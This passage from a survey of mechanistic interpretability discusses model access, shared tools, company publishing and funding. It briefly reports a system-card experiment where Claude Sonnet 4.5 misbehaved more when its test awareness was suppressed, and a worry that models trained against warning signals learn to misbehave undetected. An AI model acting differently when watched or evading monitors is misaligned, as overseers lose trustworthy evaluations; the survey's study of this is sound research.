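The clearest disagreement is between people at two companies, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, rather than between academia and industry. Gao said in a comment that his opinion was personal and didn't necessarily represent OpenAI's interpretability team. At Anthropic, Lindsey's team does practical work with an exploratory method, while Gao considers the company's circuit tracing an ambitious approach that gives up some rigour to work on larger models.

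Academics are divided too. Bau defends research driven by curiosity, while most of Orgad's co-authors work at universities and want usefulness to become a standard criterion. Two of them, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, also wrote a history of the word "mechanistic", which would be hard to justify by that criterion. Potts wants both deeper theory and more practical successes, and he wants researchers to rely less on AI safety to justify the field. Nanda's team denies that it changed direction to prove its worth to Google.

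The two camps are also on good terms. Nanda and Lindsey commented on a draft of Gao's post, and Bau and Lindsey commented on a draft of Nanda's. Each side wants the other's work to continue, and they disagree mainly about what an additional researcher should work on.

Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the ICML workshop of July 2026 to debate the question, but there seems to be no public record that anyone changed their position there. Ambitious work has continued. In April 2026 a group held its second workshop on using statistical physics to make high-confidence guarantees about models (*Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*, 2026). Seven weeks after the ICML workshop, Hilton proposed his strict test for tiny models at IPAM, where Kim also spoke about interpretability and the future of human agency (*Changing Shapes*, 2026).

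## Academic and commercial research agendas

University and company researchers work under different conditions, though they don't take opposite sides on the purpose of interpretability. Company researchers can study models whose weights outsiders never see, and they decide for themselves what to publish. University researchers depend more on grants, citations and the models that companies choose to release. These differences give the two groups reason to disagree about access, publication, research topics, credit for earlier work, and the commercial and political use of findings.

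Sharkey and colleagues write that private-sector teams strongly influence the field, but they give no figures for papers, staff or money to support this. Most of the evidence on these disputes consists of individual cases.

### Access to models and computing power

Probing, patching and steering require access to a model's activations. Customers of services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can send inputs and receive outputs but, as NDIF's *The Fabric* points out, can't observe or change the computations in between. Only Anthropic could therefore apply Ameisen and colleagues' circuit-tracing method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which it did in ten case studies in March 2025.

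Other groups soon rebuilt the method for open models. According to *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), a joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, they reproduced many of the original findings. When Google's Gemma-2-2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", for example, latents for Texas activate first, then latents that promote the word "Austin". The graph also shows shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. But the behaviours in these small models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku, where Anthropic had also found mechanisms for planning. A successful replication on Gemma supports the method but can't confirm a claim about how Haiku plans.

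Computing costs are a further obstacle. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that saving the activations for 1 billion tokens from every layer of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters takes over 130 terabytes. The model has 16 layers, and a transcoder learns from the input and output of each feed-forward block, which are both vectors of 2,048 numbers. At two bytes per number, that comes to

$$10^9 \times 16 \times 2 \times 2{,}048 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 131\ \text{TB}$$

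Researchers can avoid most of this by keeping only a small buffer of recent activations and refilling it during training. Memory use is harder to reduce. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder writes to its own layer and every later one, so a model with $n$ layers needs $n(n+1)/2$ decoder matrices, while separate transcoders for each layer need only $n$. That is 78 matrices instead of 12 for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and 3,240 instead of 80 for a model with 80 layers. Lindsey and colleagues found that separate transcoders performed worse, but not dramatically so, which helps groups with few GPUs.

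Lan and colleagues consider mechanistic interpretability highly accessible, because it needs fewer resources than other fields and doesn't rely heavily on closed academic or industry structures. This is true of much of the work. For example, the tiny XOR networks used to cast doubt on whether circuits are unique would run on a laptop. Research on behaviours that appear mainly in the most capable models, such as sophisticated planning, is less accessible.

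Sharkey and colleagues observe that the vast majority of interpretability research has covered only three families of models: convolutional image classifiers, text models like BERT and text models like GPT. They consider it a somewhat open question how well the findings apply to other models. Limited access may be one reason for the narrow range, though habit and convenience probably matter too.

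### What companies have released

Companies have also done a lot to narrow the gap. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Few university groups could have afforded to train so many. Researchers elsewhere used these SAEs to study feature absorption and, in MIB, to compare latents with neurons. Their work produced some of the best evidence against SAEs.

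Anthropic released its circuit-tracing method as a software library two months after the Haiku studies. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in its fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, which runs the website Neuronpedia. Visitors to the site can trace a circuit in a browser without renting a GPU, and by August 2025 they had generated over 7,000 graphs. The library's first version used transcoders from Gemma Scope, among others, so researchers could run Anthropic's method on a Google model.

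OpenMOSS, a Chinese research group, has since improved on Anthropic's method by adding interpretable units for attention, which the original graphs did not cover. Neuronpedia now supports the extended graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. But Anthropic hasn't released Claude's weights, so nobody outside the company can use the improved method to check the original findings about Haiku.

### NDIF and ARBOR

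Northeastern University and the Delta supercomputer centre in Illinois offer the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), another way for researchers to study large models. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds its computing resources. Researchers use NDIF through NNsight, an open-source library described in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024).

A researcher writes ordinary Python code that specifies which activations to read or replace. NNsight records the steps as a graph instead of running them immediately, then sends the graph to NDIF, which runs it on a model already in memory and returns the results. Many people can share one copy of the model this way, and an experiment may take only a fraction of a second. Traditional supercomputers don't share models like this, because they allocate machines to larger, separate jobs.

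Sharing large models saves a lot of hardware. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B among the available models. Its 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so just holding them in memory would take six of the H200 GPUs that NDIF uses. *NDIF*, a 2026 abstract about the project, attributes the field's focus on small models to computing constraints.

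NDIF hosts only open models, and it reserves its NSF-funded resources for educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. Researchers without either can download NNsight but must find GPUs elsewhere.

NNsight could in principle help with closed models too. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes it as structured access, meaning that outsiders can examine and modify a large model without obtaining its weights. A company could offer approved researchers the same arrangement, but it might hesitate because detailed activations could help a competitor copy the model.

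David Bau, who also leads NDIF, started ARBOR (Analysis of Reasoning Behavior through Open Research) to study reasoning models and reduce duplicated effort. He says in Northeastern University's *Northeastern professor leads open collaborative project to understand AI reasoning models* that each laboratory would otherwise examine the same basic things in every new model. Anyone from a university or company can use the public discussion boards to post questions, find collaborators and share partial results. More than 30 people had taken part when the article was written, and early discussions covered deceptive behaviour and how models check their work and backtrack.

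Bau argues that researchers should work together openly on basic questions and infrastructure. He doesn't expect all research to become public, and his proposal leaves companies free to keep their work on unreleased models private.

| Resource | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Trained SAEs and transcoders | Covers only Gemma models |
| Circuit-tracing library | Graphs and interventions for single prompts | Needs an open model with trained transcoders |
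| Neuronpedia | Circuit tracing in a browser | Supports a limited set of models |
| NNsight | Code to read and change activations | Users without NDIF access need their own hardware |
| NDIF | Free experiments on large open models | Requires a US affiliation or collaborator |
| ARBOR | Collaborators and shared partial results | Depends on what participants choose to share |

### Company reports and peer review

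Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research on its own website, without waiting for a journal or conference. Some of this work is deliberately informal. *Circuits Updates* (2025) says the interpretability team will probably never write papers about some of its smaller points, and asks readers to treat the monthly results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper. These updates let outsiders learn about results early, but later papers may cite them without repeating this warning.

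Peer review doesn't guarantee that a result is right, as the two conflicting papers on group operations showed. Omissions are the more serious concern about company reports. Sharkey and colleagues write that, compared with academia, companies publish selectively, often have financial conflicts of interest and may provide limited transparency. If a team tries a method on ten behaviours and describes only the three where it worked, readers can't tell a 30% success rate from a 100% one. University researchers can do the same, since successful results are easier to publish. Sharkey and colleagues give no figures for how much worse companies are.

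*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* shows that company researchers also publish their methods' failures. Its 18 authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, Decode and the non-profit EleutherAI. They report that error nodes, which represent what the transcoder fails to reproduce, are sometimes so common in a graph that researchers cannot trace the important circuits.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark at MIT had presented evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition show no such structure. Their latents work more like entries in a lookup table, each covering certain combinations of numbers. Lindsey and colleagues accept that transcoders can match a model's outputs on individual prompts and still misrepresent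 how the model organises information.

The report also describes an attempted improvement that failed. The researchers trained GPT-2's transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. This worked, but the share of influence that the graphs traced to the prompt rather than to error nodes fell from 0.723 to 0.705, so they dropped the idea. Outsiders can't tell which other failures the companies kept private, but the report shows that they don't publish only successes.

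### Claims in system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and tests. Anthropic used one to report a steering experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. Anyone can read the result, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment because it requires access to the model's activations.

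This matters more than usual because the result depended on which steering vector the researchers used. An independent team would want to try its own vectors. It could do so on an open model, which would show whether the approach works in general but not how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave. Anthropic could allow a direct check by letting outside researchers submit vectors and see the results, without giving them the weights.

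Such claims may also become legally important. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that understanding model internals could help companies meet their duty under the EU AI Act to evaluate models for systemic risks. If regulators start to accept interpretability results as evidence, they will need someone outside the company to verify those results.

The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is only one case. We would need a systematic count across companies' system cards to know how many of their claims depend on internals that outsiders can't examine.

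### How SAEs became a popular topic

Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's work often becomes a focus for the mechanistic interpretability community. Their main example is Anthropic's promising results with SAEs in 2023, which they say inspired a "flurry" of further work. They cite eleven follow-ups from 2024 alone, including a tweet announcing a set of SAEs.

At least five of the eleven examples came from teams at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so companies were following one another as much as academics were following companies. Anthropic was also not the only source of the idea, since Cunningham and colleagues published their own SAE results in 2023. The list contains only examples, so it doesn't measure what share of the field worked on SAEs.

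SAEs were also attractive to study for practical reasons, since a small group could train one on an open model and immediately have latents to examine. The concentration of effort had benefits too, because so many people trained SAEs that a benchmark like SAEBench became worth building.

Researchers can neglect simpler alternatives when a topic is popular. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, an ICML 2026 paper, claims to show for the first time that neurons in feed-forward blocks are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. About 100 of these neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. This discovery didn't require training a dictionary, yet it came more than two years after the first SAE papers. Those earlier papers did compare latents with neurons, but mostly by how easy each was to describe.

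Company researchers sometimes openly try to influence the field's priorities. In the joint report of August 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Tom McGrath of Goodfire wrote that existing tools were good enough to answer many important questions. They hoped the field would put more effort into practical insights about models. Google DeepMind announced its pragmatic turn four months later.

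Philanthropic funders also influence what researchers study. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability. They warn that some of this money could disappear if the AI alignment community lost faith in the approach. Mechanistic researchers are increasingly taking up NLP researchers' interest in linguistics and automata theory (the study of simple abstract machines), but it remains niche among them.

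### Credit for earlier work

Complaints that mechanistic researchers were rediscovering known ideas came mainly from NLP researchers, most of them at universities. In one example, Tim Davidson wrote in 2024 that it was both exciting and concerning to watch mechanistic researchers "rediscover manifolds with non-trivial topologies". A manifold is a smooth shape, such as the circle on which some models represent the days of the week.

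Some omissions of earlier work are unintentional. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who relies on them could miss the previous five years of NLP work.

Credit probably matters more to people in universities, where citations affect who gets jobs and grants. But the disputes aren't only between universities and companies, because many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability worked independently or for non-profits.

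Joint work can make it easier to share credit. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues published an account of how GPT-2 small completes a span of years with a later year. Goodfire later re-examined this behaviour with cross-layer transcoders and got somewhat different results. One latent responded only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless for the task. Hanna helped write the part of the joint report that describes these results, so readers got both the new findings and a clear reference to the old ones.

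Users can easily forget to mention shared tools, which is a problem for the people who build them. To track its impact, NDIF asks anyone who publishes with its resources to cite the NNsight paper and send an email about the work.

### Political use of findings

Sharkey and colleagues say that industry's resources and research have significantly advanced interpretability. But they warn that companies might use interpretability to serve their own interests at the expense of safety, and that selective transparency can mislead people. The group includes Joshua Batson of Anthropic and Nanda, so the warning comes partly from people in industry.

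Their example is the written evidence that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz submitted in 2023 to a UK House of Lords committee's inquiry into large language models. The firm acknowledged that advocates of AI safety rules often mention the "black box" nature of AI models, but claimed that recent advances "have resolved this issue" and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

Sharkey and colleagues call the claim false. They describe the field's progress as definite but modest, and note that developers still generally train, test and monitor AI systems with techniques that don't require understanding their internals. The claim would have been false even for much smaller models than those of 2023, because researchers had explained only selected behaviours in them.

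The example shows how a company can misuse other people's findings for lobbying. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor, so the example doesn't show that interpretability researchers at companies exaggerate their own results.

Commercial interests can also favour the opposite message. When Goodfire announced new funding in February 2026, it wrote in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that "every frontier model is a black box". Goodfire sells tools for understanding models, so it benefits when customers believe this. Its statement is still much closer to the truth than Andreessen Horowitz's.

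### What Goodfire and Martian sell

Goodfire raised $150 million in that funding round, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. It had raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, according to its law firm, Pillsbury (2025). At that time it launched Ember, a platform that gives customers direct, programmable access to the internals of AI models.

Goodfire also publishes research and teaching material. It lists guest lectures at Stanford, a fellowship programme and a February 2026 article about collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters, more than twice as many as Llama-3.1-405B has.

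Customers may influence what Goodfire studies. In *NEMI 2025 Notes*, Merck (2025) recalls a long conversation at the New England workshop with members of Goodfire's research team, who seemed to focus mostly on vision and biology models rather than reasoning models. He thought the market for interpretability services was probably the reason. This is one attendee's impression, but it makes commercial sense, since a biology company may pay to find out what a model has learned about its data.

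Goodfire's product could also affect which standards the company prefers. Because it sells the ability to edit models, it has more reason to favour tests of whether an edit produces the intended effect than tests of whether an explanation is complete or unique, which customers may not need. There is no evidence here that Goodfire has pushed for standards that suit its business, and its researchers helped document the failures of transcoders.

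Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* reports that AI safety researchers have debated the company's turn towards "intentional design", which uses interpretability during training. Some worry that this could make interpretability less useful as an independent check, since a model trained against a warning signal may learn to misbehave without triggering it. Goodfire could reply that understanding what a model learns is most valuable while there is still time to change it. Both points are reasonable, and developers could reduce the risk by keeping some tests out of training.

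Martian, the company linked to the auditing proposal by Lan and colleagues, is best known for a router that sends each prompt to the language model it predicts will respond best. Routing depends on predicting how models will behave, so Martian itself has a use for reliable interpretability.

Lan and colleagues try to limit any one organisation's influence. They want the community to base standards on open evidence, rather than leave them to "potentially corruptible authorities" whose reasons are opaque. This would help, but whoever ran the platform would still have some power, for instance over the choice of experts who verify the guidelines.

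### Money and careers across the divide

Funders often support both academic and commercial research. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, invested in Goodfire's 2026 funding round. He also co-founded Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that paid for *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which warns about private influence. These ties make it hard to separate academic money from commercial money, though they don't mean that he influenced either project.

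People also move between universities and companies. Wes Gurnee worked on interpretability as a doctoral student at MIT before he joined Anthropic and helped develop circuit tracing. Jack Merullo went from Brown University to Goodfire. Two examples can't show whether universities are losing researchers faster than they train them. That would require a systematic count of moves in both directions.

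Such a count would also have to account for people affiliated with both academia and industry. Hanna, for example, worked on Anthropic's circuit-tracing library as an Anthropic fellow while he was a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam.
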